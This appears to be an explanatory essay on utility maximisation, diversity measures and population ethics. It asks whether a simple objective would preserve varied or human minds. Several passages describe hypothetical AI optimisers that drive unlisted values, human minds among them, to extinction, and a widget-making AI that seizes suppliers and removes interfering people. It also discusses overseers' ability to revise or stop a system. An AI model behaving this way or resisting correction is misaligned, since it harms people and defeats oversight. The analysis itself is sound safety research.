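# Can maximising a simple utility function preserve diversity and human minds?

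## Expected utility, simple utility functions and what would be preserved

Decision theorists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Some utility functions can be stated in a few words, such as the total amount of happiness or the number of paperclips in existence. A powerful agent with such a function seems bound to find whatever scores best per unit of matter and energy, and then make as much of that as it can. The result would be a monoculture, a world made almost entirely of copies of one kind of thing or life. Human minds would survive only if they happened to score best, or for as long as the agent had some use for them.

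Discussions of this prospect often use two imaginary cases. The paperclip maximiser is an agent, usually an AI system, whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips. Writers on AI use it to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself lead the agent to give up paperclips. Hedonium is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit. It is the harder case because many people think that pleasure is good and that more of it is better, whereas nobody thinks the same of paperclips. A universe full of hedonium could contain more pleasure than any alternative but no friendships and nobody who remembers Earth.

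Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, raised this worry in essays from 2007 to 2011. He kept meeting people who believed they had found the one simple utility function that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would need. In *Fake Utility Functions*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he replied that a utility function can have any number of terms, and that human values have a great many. The philosopher William MacAskill works from population ethics, the study of how to rank outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. In Forethought's *The Saturation View*, a draft he released in April 2026, he described the "Monoculture Problem", which is that on almost all existing theories in population ethics, the best use of fixed resources is to copy the most efficient life over and over. Yudkowsky feared that a designer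 would leave something out of the function, while MacAskill is criticising theories that philosophers hold deliberately.

### Expected utility

Agents rarely know what their actions will lead to, so a ranking of outcomes does not yet tell them what to do. Expected utility maximisation fills the gap: choose the action whose outcomes have the highest probability-weighted average utility. In symbols, with $P_A(o)$ for the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $A$, and $U(o)$ for its utility,

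$$EU(A) = \sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o).$$

*Expected Utility Maximization*, by Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, describes a donor with a fixed sum choosing between two charities. Charity A will certainly save one patient. Charity B will treat 1,000 people with an old medicine that has a 1% chance of working for all of them and a 99% chance of working for none. If utility is the number of lives saved, A has an expected utility of 1 and B has 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the donor should pick B, even though B will most likely save nobody.

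If the donor's utility function is instead the natural logarithm of one plus the number of lives saved, Charity A scores ln 2, about 0.69, and Charity B scores 0.01 × ln 1,001, about 0.07, so the donor should pick A. Few people would defend valuing lives logarithmically, but both donors maximise expected utility and differ only in their utility functions.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and staying dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4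 and leaving it has 4.4. Leaving it is now the better choice, so utilities must measure how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another.

Where could such numbers come from? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived them from choices between lotteries. A traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least might be indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a quarter chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok must be at 0.75. Their theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in full, rests on four axioms about preferences between lotteries:

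- Completeness. Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity. If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence. If B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent mixes each of them with the same chance of the same third thing.

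An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. That function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. Independence has drawn the most criticism, but the theorem implies little even if all four axioms hold.

Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so doubling the chance of a prize doubles what that prize contributes to the average. It doesn't restrict how the utility of an outcome depends on what the outcome contains, and an outcome can be an entire world with its history. Suppose an agent gives utility 1 to a world of poets, 1 to a world of mathematicians, and 2 to a world with half of each. The axioms allow this. They do require the agent to value a coin toss between the all-poet world and the all-mathematician world at exactly 1. That seems right, since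 the toss yields a monoculture whichever way the coin lands. An agent can therefore obey every axiom and still want variety inside the world it brings about.

Some of this freedom is easy to miss because "utility" has more than one meaning. Bentham and Mill used it to mean pleasure or happiness, while contemporary decision theorists usually mean only a measure of preference. In the second sense, total happiness is one of indefinitely many utility functions. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian mention a man called Bob who cares about little except how many corn fritters he eats, and he too can maximise his utility function perfectly.

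### Two meanings of "simple"

People who call a utility function simple may have either of two properties in mind.

A utility function can be simple in two senses. It can be short to describe, which computer scientists measure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. It can also be linear, meaning that each further unit of a thing adds the same value however much of it already exists. Total happiness and the number of paperclips have both properties, which is probably why people so easily confuse the two senses.

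A utility function can be simple without being linear. "The logarithm of the number of paperclips" is barely longer than "the number of paperclips", but under it, going from 1,000 paperclips to 2,000 adds only as much value as going from one to two. Functions like this, in which each further unit adds less than the one before, are called concave. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that the value of money works this way, so a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a 50% chance of winning 20,000, but a poor man cannot.

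| | Linear in quantity | Not linear in quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Short to describe | The number of paperclips; total happiness | The logarithm of the number of paperclips; the number of kinds of mind that exist |
| Long to describe | A thousand different goods, each with its own fixed weight | Quite possibly, what people value |

A concave utility function does not necessarily favour variety. The logarithm of a total rises whenever the total rises, so an agent that can foresee the results of its actions will make as many paperclips whether it maximises the total or its logarithm. Only its attitude to gambles will differ. Concavity favours variety only if it applies to each kind of thing separately, so that the agent gains more by starting on a second kind than by adding to the first.

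### The complexity-of-value thesis

Yudkowsky's objection concerns description length. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that do what people would want), makes the general claim that no short, direct statement of a goal would lead an AI to produce acceptably good results. The claim applies only to attempts to write the goal down directly. It does not rule out instructing an AI to learn what people value by studying them, and that instruction might be fairly short.

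The first of three supporting claims is that what people want consists of many independent facts that no single rule generates. The entry quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things with final value, meaning that people value them for their own sake, among them knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, and "adventure and novelty". The reply that happiness alone would be enough, because people want freedom for the happiness it brings, treats freedom as having only instrumental value, the value of a means. An agent maximising happiness with only a little influence might add some freedom to add some happiness. One with a great deal of influence would look for a more efficient means, and might settle on brains fixed at maximum happiness with no freedom at all.

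The second claim is that nobody will find a clever compression of human values. Arbital supports it by counting how few strings can be compressed. Of all strings 1,000 bytes long, fewer than one in 1,024 can be shortened to 990 bytes. The true share is far smaller, around one in 10²⁴, because ten bytes are eighty bits. But the count applies to strings picked at random, whereas human values came from evolution, which may itself have a short description. Arbital acknowledges that a small program might in principle locate human values by re-running evolutionary histories until something like humanity appeared. Such a program would need an enormous amount of computing power and would create and discard whole intelligent species. The thesis is therefore about methods that someone could and should use, and the counting argument gives a reason to presume that no clever compression will be found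 but does not prove it.

The third claim, fragility of value, is that leaving out one part of human values can destroy most of the value of an optimised future. An AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value, rather than the 95% one would have hoped for. The entry's example is an AI that understands everything about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to live it. This example is persuasive, but it favours the claim because consciousness works like a factor that multiplies everything else. If some other value simply adds to the rest, leaving it out loses only that value. The example can't show how much of human value behaves like consciousness in this respect.

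The thesis concerns whether a short goal would produce a future that is good overall by human standards. Even if all of it is true, it does not settle whether such a goal would preserve many kinds of mind, which is a much narrower achievement. A short function might do this while failing at nearly everything else on Frankena's list.

### What counts as diversity

*A general framework for analysing diversity in science, technology and society* (Stirling, 2007) identifies three properties that any diverse collection needs, none sufficient alone: how many kinds it has, how evenly its members are spread over them, and how much the kinds differ. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) illustrates each with animals. Twenty species are more diverse than ten. Three species with 100 members each are more diverse than three with 150, 100 and 50. Five species of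 bird and five of insect are more diverse than ten species of insect.

Number and evenness can pull in opposite directions. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, compares two communities of birds, one with four species of which a single species dominates, the other with three species in equal numbers. Ecologists who prize rare species call the first more diverse, and those who care about balance call the second more diverse. A family of measures known as the Hill numbers covers the whole range of opinion. If $p_i$ is the share of the total that belongs to kind $i$, then

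$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)},$$

where a larger $q$ gives less weight to rare kinds. (At $q = 1$, where the formula breaks down, its limit takes over.) At $q = 0$ the measure just counts the kinds present. At $q = 2$ the community of 150, 100 and 50 comes out at about 2.57 "effective" species, against 3 for the even one. Leinster gives a more striking case: there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human. $D_0$ is 8 and $D_2$ is about 1.0002.

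The same arithmetic applies to minds. Imagine a future that is 99.99% hedonium, with a small reserve in which every present kind of mind carries on. It is at least as diverse as the present if we count kinds of mind, but a monoculture by any measure that gives real weight to evenness. Preserving human minds is therefore a much weaker demand than evenness, and an agent with a galaxy could meet it with a small share of its resources.

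Basic Hill numbers also don't measure how much the kinds differ, so a thousand slightly different pleasure-machines would score as well as a thousand different civilisations. Leinster describes versions that correct for similarity. But no formula determines where one kind ends and the next begins. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* makes explicit that the number of kinds can never exceed the number of categories in the chosen classification. Humanity counts as one kind of mind or eight billion, depending on that classification.

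### Which human minds

"Preserving human cognition" can mean that minds of the human kind continue to exist or that the people alive now do, and this ambiguity matters more than the other issues discussed here. A kind is a type of mind that can have many copies, and an individual is one particular mind.

An agent could preserve humans as a kind without preserving the individuals now alive, or the reverse. It could kill everyone on Earth and then create ten billion new people with human brains and human cultures, so that the kind survived but none of the original individuals did. Or it could let the present population live for a million years, changing by small steps that each person welcomes, until nothing recognisably human remained. On many views of personal identity, those individuals would still have survived, even though humans as a kind had not.

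Measures of diversity concern only the survival of kinds. Each Hill number depends only on each kind's share of the population, so replacing a person with another of the same kind leaves it unchanged. MacAskill's intuition that a varied world is better than a uniform one has the same limit. The Forethought draft compares a vast population of very different people, all living excellent lives, with an equally large population of copies of the best-off among them. Most readers will prefer the first, but neither world has to contain anyone who exists today.

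Three questions remain. Does simplicity, in either sense, lead to uniformity? Can anyone write variety into a utility function and get the variety they intended, rather than a poor imitation? And if the results are still bad, is the cause maximising itself, or what the function left out?

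## Why a simple total favours a single kind of thing

Suppose an agent has 100 units of some resource, such as energy or computing time, and can turn them into two kinds of thing. By the agent's utility function, each unit spent on kind A produces 1.00 units of value, and each unit spent on kind B produces 0.99. A and B might be two designs for a happy mind, one very slightly more efficient than the other. If the agent spends $x$ units on A and the rest on B, the total is

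$$1.00\,x + 0.99\,(100 - x) = 99 + 0.01\,x.$$

Every unit the agent moves from B to A raises the total, so the agent makes only A and scores 100. An even split would have scored 99.5. The Hill number $D_2$, which measures the effective number of kinds, is two for the even split and one for the agent's choice. The agent has therefore given up half the available diversity for about half a per cent more value.

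### Linear totals and corner solutions

The agent never has a reason to stop partway, because its objective is linear. The hundredth unit of A adds as much as the first did, so if the first switch from B to A is worth making, all the others are too. Economists call this a corner solution. With two kinds, the possible splits form a line, with all-A at one end and all-B at the other. With three kinds they form a triangle, and with more kinds a shape in more dimensions, but every corner is still a monoculture. If kind $i$ yields $v_i$ per unit and the budget is $R$, then

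$$\sum_i v_i x_i \le v_{\max} R,$$

and the two sides are equal only if the agent spends everything on kinds that yield $v_{\max}$.

The size of the gap between the kinds makes no difference. B would get nothing whether its yield were 0.999999 or 0.01, and if an engineer raised its yield to 1.01, the agent would switch the entire budget to B. To receive any resources, human minds would therefore have to be the best possible producers of whatever the function counts. This is unlikely, because human brains evolved for survival and reproduction, not to produce as much happiness as possible from each unit of energy.

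The agent also wouldn't keep a small reserve of human minds just because doing so took few resources. Spending one unit of the budget on B lowers the total the agent can reach by 0.01, and spending it on a kind that yields nothing lowers it by 1. An agent with a galaxy could leave the solar system alone by giving up less than a billionth of its resources, but that would still reduce its total, so a linear maximiser wouldn't do it without getting something in return.

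Linearity is the only one of the two senses of "simple" that matters here. Maximising a total with fixed weights would still put all resources into one kind of good, however long the list of goods. A function that is concave in each kind can avoid this even if it is short.

If B also yielded 1.00, every split would score 100, and the agent would have no reason to choose a mixture over a monoculture, or the reverse. A difference in the ninth decimal place would be enough to make it put everything into the higher-yielding option again. Exact ties are most likely between things that differ only in ways that don't affect the score, such as the same blissful experience against a red or a blue background. A world full of these variants would count as having many kinds, but a diversity measure that corrects for similarity would barely distinguish it from a monoculture. Several very different designs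 could also be exactly as good as one another, but human minds would be safe only if they were one of those designs.

Diminishing returns in production are a better defence. Suppose A gets harder to make as the agent makes more of it, so that after $x$ units of resources the next unit yields $1.00 - 0.001x$, and the same holds for B, starting from 0.99. The agent then does best when the two yields are equal, which means putting 55 of its 100 units into A and 45 into B. This mixture scores about 97.0, while making only A scores 95. A small fall in yield is enough to produce a nearly even split, even though the agent still values each thing it makes at a fixed rate.

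But the resources needed for each extra unit have to rise separately for each kind, perhaps because A needs a rare ingredient that B doesn't. If they rise because all matter is getting harder to collect, both kinds are affected equally and A stays ahead. A kind also needs a fairly high yield to be included at all. In this example, the agent would make none of a third kind whose first unit yielded less than 0.945. For minds that run on computers, the resources needed for each extra mind may hardly rise. In the Forethought draft, MacAskill worries that a future civilisation could search for the most efficient design for a digital mind and then copy that mind perfectly, on an enormous scale.

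The agent might also be short of more than one resource. Suppose A needs one unit of matter and two of energy, B needs two of matter and one of energy, each is worth 1, and the agent has three units of both resources. It could make one and a half of A or one and a half of B, but one of each gives a total of 2. Such mixtures are limited, because a linear problem always has a best plan that uses no more kinds than there are scarce resources. An agent short of five resources need never make more than five kinds of thing.

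### Noah's ark

Even maximising diversity can produce all-or-nothing answers. In *The Noah's Ark Problem*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) asked how best to preserve the diversity of species on a limited budget. Noah can't take every species, and boarding the ark stands for any conservation project that raises a species' chance of survival, up to some maximum, at some cost. Weitzman treats each species as a library whose books are genes, and different libraries may hold some of the same books.

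Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) quotes Weitzman's main result, which he calls "extreme". The best policy spends the whole budget on giving a favoured group of species as much protection as possible, and leaves all the others with the least. In the blog's example, one species has a 99% chance of survival and another has a 1% chance. Noah can raise either chance by one percentage point for the same money, and he should help the species that is already nearly safe.

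The reason is the shared genes. Suppose each species has $u$ genes of its own, they share another $s$, and their chances of survival, $p_1$ and $p_2$, are independent. The expected number of surviving genes is

$$u\,p_1 + u\,p_2 + s\,(p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2).$$

An extra percentage point of survival probability adds $0.01(u + 0.99s)$ if it goes to the safe species and $0.01(u + 0.01s)$ if it goes to the endangered one. Helping the endangered species does almost nothing for the shared genes, because the safe species will probably preserve them anyway. Compromises also do badly under this formula. If each species has a 50% chance of surviving, the shared genes survive with probability 0.75. Making one species certain to survive and the other certain to die raises that probability to 1 and leaves the expected number of unique genes unchanged.

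Noah's best policy is extreme, but it still protects more than one species. Each species can absorb only so much protection, so once Noah has done all he can for one, he spends what is left on the next. Similarly, in the example of A and B, if A could absorb at most 60 units, the agent would spend the other 40 on B. A ceiling on each kind therefore produces variety only among the kinds near the top of the ranking.

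Weitzman also gave Noah an approximate rule for ranking species, which is to board first those with the highest value of

$$R = (D + U)\,\frac{\Delta P}{C}.$$

Here $D$ is how distinctive the species is, $U$ is its direct usefulness or appeal, $\Delta P$ is the gain in its chance of survival, and $C$ is the cost. Weitzman had already separated distinctiveness from usefulness in an earlier paper, *What to Preserve*, which defines diversity as collective dissimilarity and allows direct benefits to be added to it. An agent that ranked minds in this way would rank humans high if nothing else resembled them, but much lower if it had already secured something similar. According to Marginal Revolution, the result depends on linearity assumptions and could reverse in a particular case, but the general tendency should hold.

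### Variety and Homogeneity

Many theories of what makes a world good are not linear totals, but MacAskill argues that nearly all of them still favour uniformity. He compares two equally large worlds, Variety and Homogeneity. The people in Variety are very different from one another, but the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Everyone in Homogeneity is a perfect copy of the best-off person in Variety.

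His proof uses two principles that almost every prominent theory of population ethics accepts:

- Pareto. If two worlds contain the same individuals, and in one of them everyone is at least as well off and someone is better off, then that world is better.
- Anonymity. If two worlds contain the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, then they are equally good.

Suppose Variety contains three people: a poet with a welfare of 98, a sailor with 99 and a mathematician with 100.

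1. Raise the poet and the sailor to 100, leaving their lives as different as before. By Pareto, this new world, Variety*, is better than Variety.
2. Homogeneity contains three copies of the mathematician, each at 100. Variety* also contains three people at 100, so by Anonymity the two worlds are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is as good as Variety*, and Variety* is better than Variety. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

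Step 1, which uses Pareto, removes no variety, since the poet is still a poet. All the variety is lost in step 2, when two mathematicians replace the poet and the sailor, which Anonymity counts as no change in value. Someone who thinks Variety is better can therefore accept step 1 and reject Anonymity.

Anonymity expresses what MacAskill calls formal welfarism, the view that welfare levels alone are enough to evaluate a world. He argues that a formally welfarist theory must either rank Homogeneity above Variety or treat the two worlds as incomparable. The short summary from Forethought lists several theories that rank Homogeneity higher. In the example of the poet, the sailor and the mathematician, total welfare is 300 in Homogeneity and 297 in Variety, and average welfare is 100 and 99. A critical-level theory, which subtracts a fixed amount from each life before adding them up, gives 150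 and 147 if that amount is 50. Even an egalitarian theory ranks Homogeneity higher, because welfare there is perfectly equal.

Concavity alone doesn't change the ranking. A theory could add up the square roots of people's welfare, so that gains matter more for those who are worse off. It would still rank Homogeneity above Variety, because every life in Homogeneity is at least as good as the best life in Variety. A theory that uses only welfare levels can't apply concavity to each kind of life separately, because welfare levels don't show which kind a life is.

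The comparison of the two worlds has so far ignored the resources each would need. MacAskill takes these into account in what he calls the Monoculture Recommendation, the claim that for any fixed stock of resources, no population they could produce is better than one made up only of identical copies of a small number of beings. This allows for a few kinds instead of one, but that would still be a drastic loss of variety.

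*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* argues that, under certain circumstances, a wide range of theories that don't simply add up welfare, including average utilitarianism, converge with theories that do. Suppose a trillion people exist, with an average welfare of 50. Adding 1,000 people at 60 raises the average by about one hundred-millionth, and adding 2,000 raises it by almost exactly twice as much. When an agent's choices affect only a small part of a very large population, the average is close to linear in the number of people the agent adds, so the corner argument applies again.

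Several critics accept the proof but deny that there is a problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some particular person's life worse and nobody's better. *The reified referent* also rejects the claim that a change can improve a world without benefiting any individual. In a follow-up to the Forethought draft, MacAskill replies that the same reasoning would rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge beyond their effect on people's welfare. He also points out that most people would choose a life of many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of their best moment, even though this makes some moments worse than they could have been.

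Thornley's objection also relies on the same people existing in both worlds. If the copies in Homogeneity are not the poet and the sailor, choosing Variety makes nobody worse off and only changes which people exist.

A commenter on the forum version of the Forethought draft also objects that people dislike the thought of Homogeneity because they imagine being bored there. The welfare levels in the example already include any boredom, so treating sameness as a further harm would count the boredom twice. This may well explain part of the intuition. But this objection, like Thornley's, only gives us a reason to mind the loss of variety less, and no reason to think that a simple total would prevent it.

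A more serious challenge to the Monoculture Recommendation is that welfare may depend on a person's surroundings as well as on what goes on inside their head, as one reader points out in a comment on MacAskill's follow-up to the Forethought draft. If relationships are part of a good life, and a friendship with one's own clone is worth less than a friendship with someone different, then lives would be worse in a world of identical people. The best-off person in Variety may owe much of her welfare to friends who are nothing like her. In a world of only her copies, the copies would have no such friends, so they would be worse off than she was.

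Suppose that A and B yield 1.00 and 0.99 per unit among their own kind, but 1.20 each when they live together in equal numbers. The agent would then spend 50 units on each and score 120. It would still be making copies, but of a pair. If welfare depends on a richer set of relationships, the agent might copy a village or an entire civilisation. The reader who raised the point accepts that the agent would still make copies, but finds this much less disturbing, since a universe of copies of an improved Earth is not obviously worse than a more varied one.

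This is a real defence of variety, because a world made of identical communities, each with a thousand equally common kinds of mind, has a thousand effective kinds however many times the agent copies the community. But the defence protects human minds only if they belong in the best community. It also depends on the theory of welfare. If the utility function counts pleasure, and pleasure depends only on what happens inside a mind, the agent can produce the feeling of friendship without creating any friends. Total happiness, the simple utility function that people propose most often, is usually understood this way, so the defence fails for it.

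### What the objective leaves out

In the example, B lost although the agent's utility function counted it at almost full value. Things the function leaves out altogether are in a worse position. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned that a system optimising a function of $n$ variables, when its objective depends on only $k$ of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

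Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem along these lines. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and increasing any attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a minimum level. The person wants a robot to improve the world but can't describe everything that matters, so the robot receives a proxy objective that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$. The robot then changes the world in small steps until the proxy is as high as possible.

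They first show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it a little and using the room this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the world would not have settled. This is the same swap that moved resources from B to A, except that a missing attribute has a yield of exactly zero.

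For human minds, the lowest possible level is extinction. But the model assumes that the robot can raise any attribute in the proxy without help from the attributes left out of it. If the robot needed people to run its factories, it would have a reason to keep them alive for as long as it needed them.

The main theorem concerns how bad the outcome is for the person. It covers every incomplete proxy that rises with each of its attributes, and two conditions are enough for the robot to push the person's utility eventually below any level, however low:

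- For every level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad.
- At least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

Compactness is also necessary. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy that a robot can pursue forever while the person's utility keeps returning to at least some fixed level.

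Under some technical assumptions, compactness holds if a person's sensitivity to each attribute never rises and eventually shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Sensitivity is the utility gained from a little more of the attribute, divided by the room it takes up. Diminishing marginal utility can make sensitivity fall, and so can each addition taking up more room than the last. An incomplete objective does harm because people want a balance of different things, so a person with purely linear tastes can escape it. For example, if utility is the sum of two attributes and the constraint is that they add up to at most 100, a robot can move the world from 50 and 50 to 1,000 and −900 without making the person worse off.

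In the paper's main example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best possible outcome has all four at 5, for a total of 20. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. As it raises the proxy, total utility can climb to 20, but the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

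Halfway through, the proxy would have seemed to be working well. The final loss in this example is modest because the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero. Unlimited losses require an attribute that can keep getting worse, such as suffering, whereas the number of human minds cannot fall below zero.

Some writers doubt that Russell's warning applies to real agents. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that an agent would push variables to extremes only if it knew its environment perfectly, and no real agent does. Ignorance does give an agent a reason to leave alone anything that might affect its goal. But this protection is instrumental too, and it weakens as the agent learns what it can do without.

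Perhaps the agent could aim for an ordinary amount instead of a maximum. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that makes widgets and has a target of exactly 15, with utility $-(v - 15)^2$ for an output of $v$. Its expected utility is

$$-\operatorname{Var}(v) - (E[v] - 15)^2.$$

Ordinary production can bring the average to 15 and make the second term zero, but the variance remains because accidents and shortages can always change the output. The AI can therefore still gain by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers and removing people who might interfere. These gains shrink as the variance falls, so even a small penalty for seizing control could outweigh them, but only if the utility function included one.

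*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper with work on limiting optimisation power. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose restricting what the robot may change, or letting the person revise the proxy as the world changes. If the robot must keep every attribute missing from the proxy exactly at its starting value, and the proxy matches the person's utility for the remaining attributes, every gain in the proxy is a real gain for the person. But the robot would have to protect many things that nobody has listed.

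Revising the proxy works only under some conditions. In the worst case, a robot could do enormous damage to an attribute missing from the proxy to raise the proxy slightly, and the person's safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient: whenever it lowers a missing attribute, it puts all the freed resources into raising the proxy. The person can then repeatedly choose the attributes to which utility is currently most sensitive and let the robot improve them for a short time.

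In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right proxy at the start, when they are at 1 and the other two are at 7. The designers should change the proxy or stop the system once all four reach 5. This works only if the system changes the world no faster than people can react and does not prevent them from changing its objective.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. At each step, the person picks the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot trades one against the other while holding everything else fixed. This is guaranteed only if people know how much they care about every attribute at every moment, including the ones they could not put into the original objective.

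## The boredom argument and whether variety arises by itself

Variety is easy to leave out of an objective, because people rarely think of it as a goal until it is missing. Yudkowsky argued in two essays from January 2009, *In Praise of Boredom* and *Value is Fragile*, that this one omission could ruin the future. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. He says such a mind would find the best experience it could and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach.

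Variety in the far future has to come from somewhere, and his argument tries to rule out every source but one:

- Other human values would not supply variety. A mind that had all of them would still replay its best experience.
- The usefulness of variety would not supply it for long. Most expected utility maximisers would explore only as much as it paid to, and then repeat the best option they had found.
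- That leaves agents who want variety for its own sake. Unless they shape the future, it will be dull.

### What boredom is

Yudkowsky thinks people want novelty in activities that are less basic than breathing and more specific than thinking. People can't help repeating activities as basic as breathing, which support everything else they do. Activities as general as thinking leave room for an immense range of particular thoughts, and a scientist who got bored with changing her beliefs in response to evidence would stop being a scientist. Between these two levels, an activity is novel only if it can teach people something they don't already know, so playing one level of a video game for ever is boring even if the pixels change colour slightly each time.

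Boredom evolved because it made our ancestors explore, but people now want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using contraception. A species with a different evolutionary history might have a different kind of boredom, or none. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, every member of an alien civilisation keeps replaying the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, while unconscious machines search for a better one. Aliens who got bored much faster than we do would never play a game long enough to get good at it.

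Early commenters on *In Praise of Boredom* doubted that people care about novelty this much. They said that some people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and that some have played Mario Kart thousands of times and still have fun. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions in *An even deeper atheism* that several of his friends would be content with a future that repeated the best experiences for ever. The argument may therefore describe a loss for Yudkowsky and many others, but not for everyone.

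Another commenter pointed out that people regain interest in a pleasure after a break, so someone who eats strawberries every six months may never enjoy them less. If interest in every pleasure recovers within six months, a person with 200 pleasures could enjoy a different one each day and repeat the cycle forever. An agent maximising total happiness would then have a reason to supply all 200. But it would lose that reason once it could alter people so that they never tired of strawberries, or replace them with minds that never tired of anything.

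The claim that other human values would not supply variety also needs an assumption. People value knowledge, and nobody can discover the same thing twice. A mind that wanted to know as many truths as possible would have to keep learning even if it could not be bored. The replay follows if the mind scores each moment without regard to what came before and then adds up the scores. The moment with the best mixture of beauty, friendship and excitement is then the best choice every time, for the same reason that kind A received the whole budget in the earlier example. Yudkowsky could answer that wanting one's discoveries to be new is part of boredom, but then the imaginary mind has lost much more than one value.

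Boredom also concerns what happens within a single life. If a trillion copies of one person each lived through the same thousand years of adventures, learning something new every day, none of them would ever be bored, but the world would be a monoculture. An agent that wanted to prevent this would have to care about repetition between lives as well as within them.

### Exploring for as long as it pays

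Critics have mostly attacked the claim that the usefulness of variety runs out. One early critic replied that any capable agent will avoid repetition, because getting stuck on a single activity is a common way to fail. An agent that needs science, new technology and spaceships has to keep trying new things, so its designers don't need to add boredom as a separate value. On this view, human boredom approximates efficient search. The critic gave the example of a gold-mining agent that will never get bored with digging but will get bored with unprofitable scientific research.

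This example supports Yudkowsky. The miner gives up the research once it stops being worthwhile and then digs for ever, which is how he expects a paperclip maximiser to behave. At first the maximiser would put a great deal of effort into finding better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. As it found fewer improvements, it would shift effort from thinking to production, always using the best method it had found so far.

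How quickly does exploration fall off? Suppose an agent must choose again and again between two options, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 60%. The agent knows neither figure and can learn only by trying. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that a learner can't do well in all such problems without a certain amount of exploration. If the worse option succeeds with probability $p$ and the better one with probability $q$, then over a long run of $T$ attempts such a learner must expect to try the worse option at least about

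$$\frac{\ln T}{D}, \qquad D = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

times. Here $D$ measures how much evidence each trial gives, on average, that the worse option really is worse.

The logarithm comes from how sure the learner must be before it gives up on an option. If the worse option were actually as good as the other, the chance of it doing this badly over $n$ trials would be roughly $e^{-nD}$. Wrongly giving up on a good option could lose the learner a number of successes proportional to $T$, so the learner has to bring that chance down to about $1/T$. This takes $n = \ln T / D$ trials.

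For 50% and 60%, $D$ is about 0.0204. The best learning methods come close to the bound in long runs, so a good learner would try the worse option about 680 times in a million attempts and about 1,000 times in a billion. The worse option's share of attempts falls from about 0.07% to 0.0001%, and continues towards zero as the run gets longer.

With more options, exploring takes longer but ends the same way. Suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time and 999 others succeed 50% of the time. The formula, which is only a rough guide for short runs, then gives about 676,000 trials of the worse options in a million attempts, but only about a million in a billion attempts, or 0.1%. An option that succeeds only 10% of the time would need about 25 trials in a million attempts, so an agent that tested human minds and found them far below the best option would soon stop testing them.

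Even these figures may be too high, because an agent that understands its options well enough can compare them without trying them. Yudkowsky makes this point about his video-game aliens, who might find a better game by abstract reasoning instead of playing thousands of bad ones.

### Changing environments and rivals

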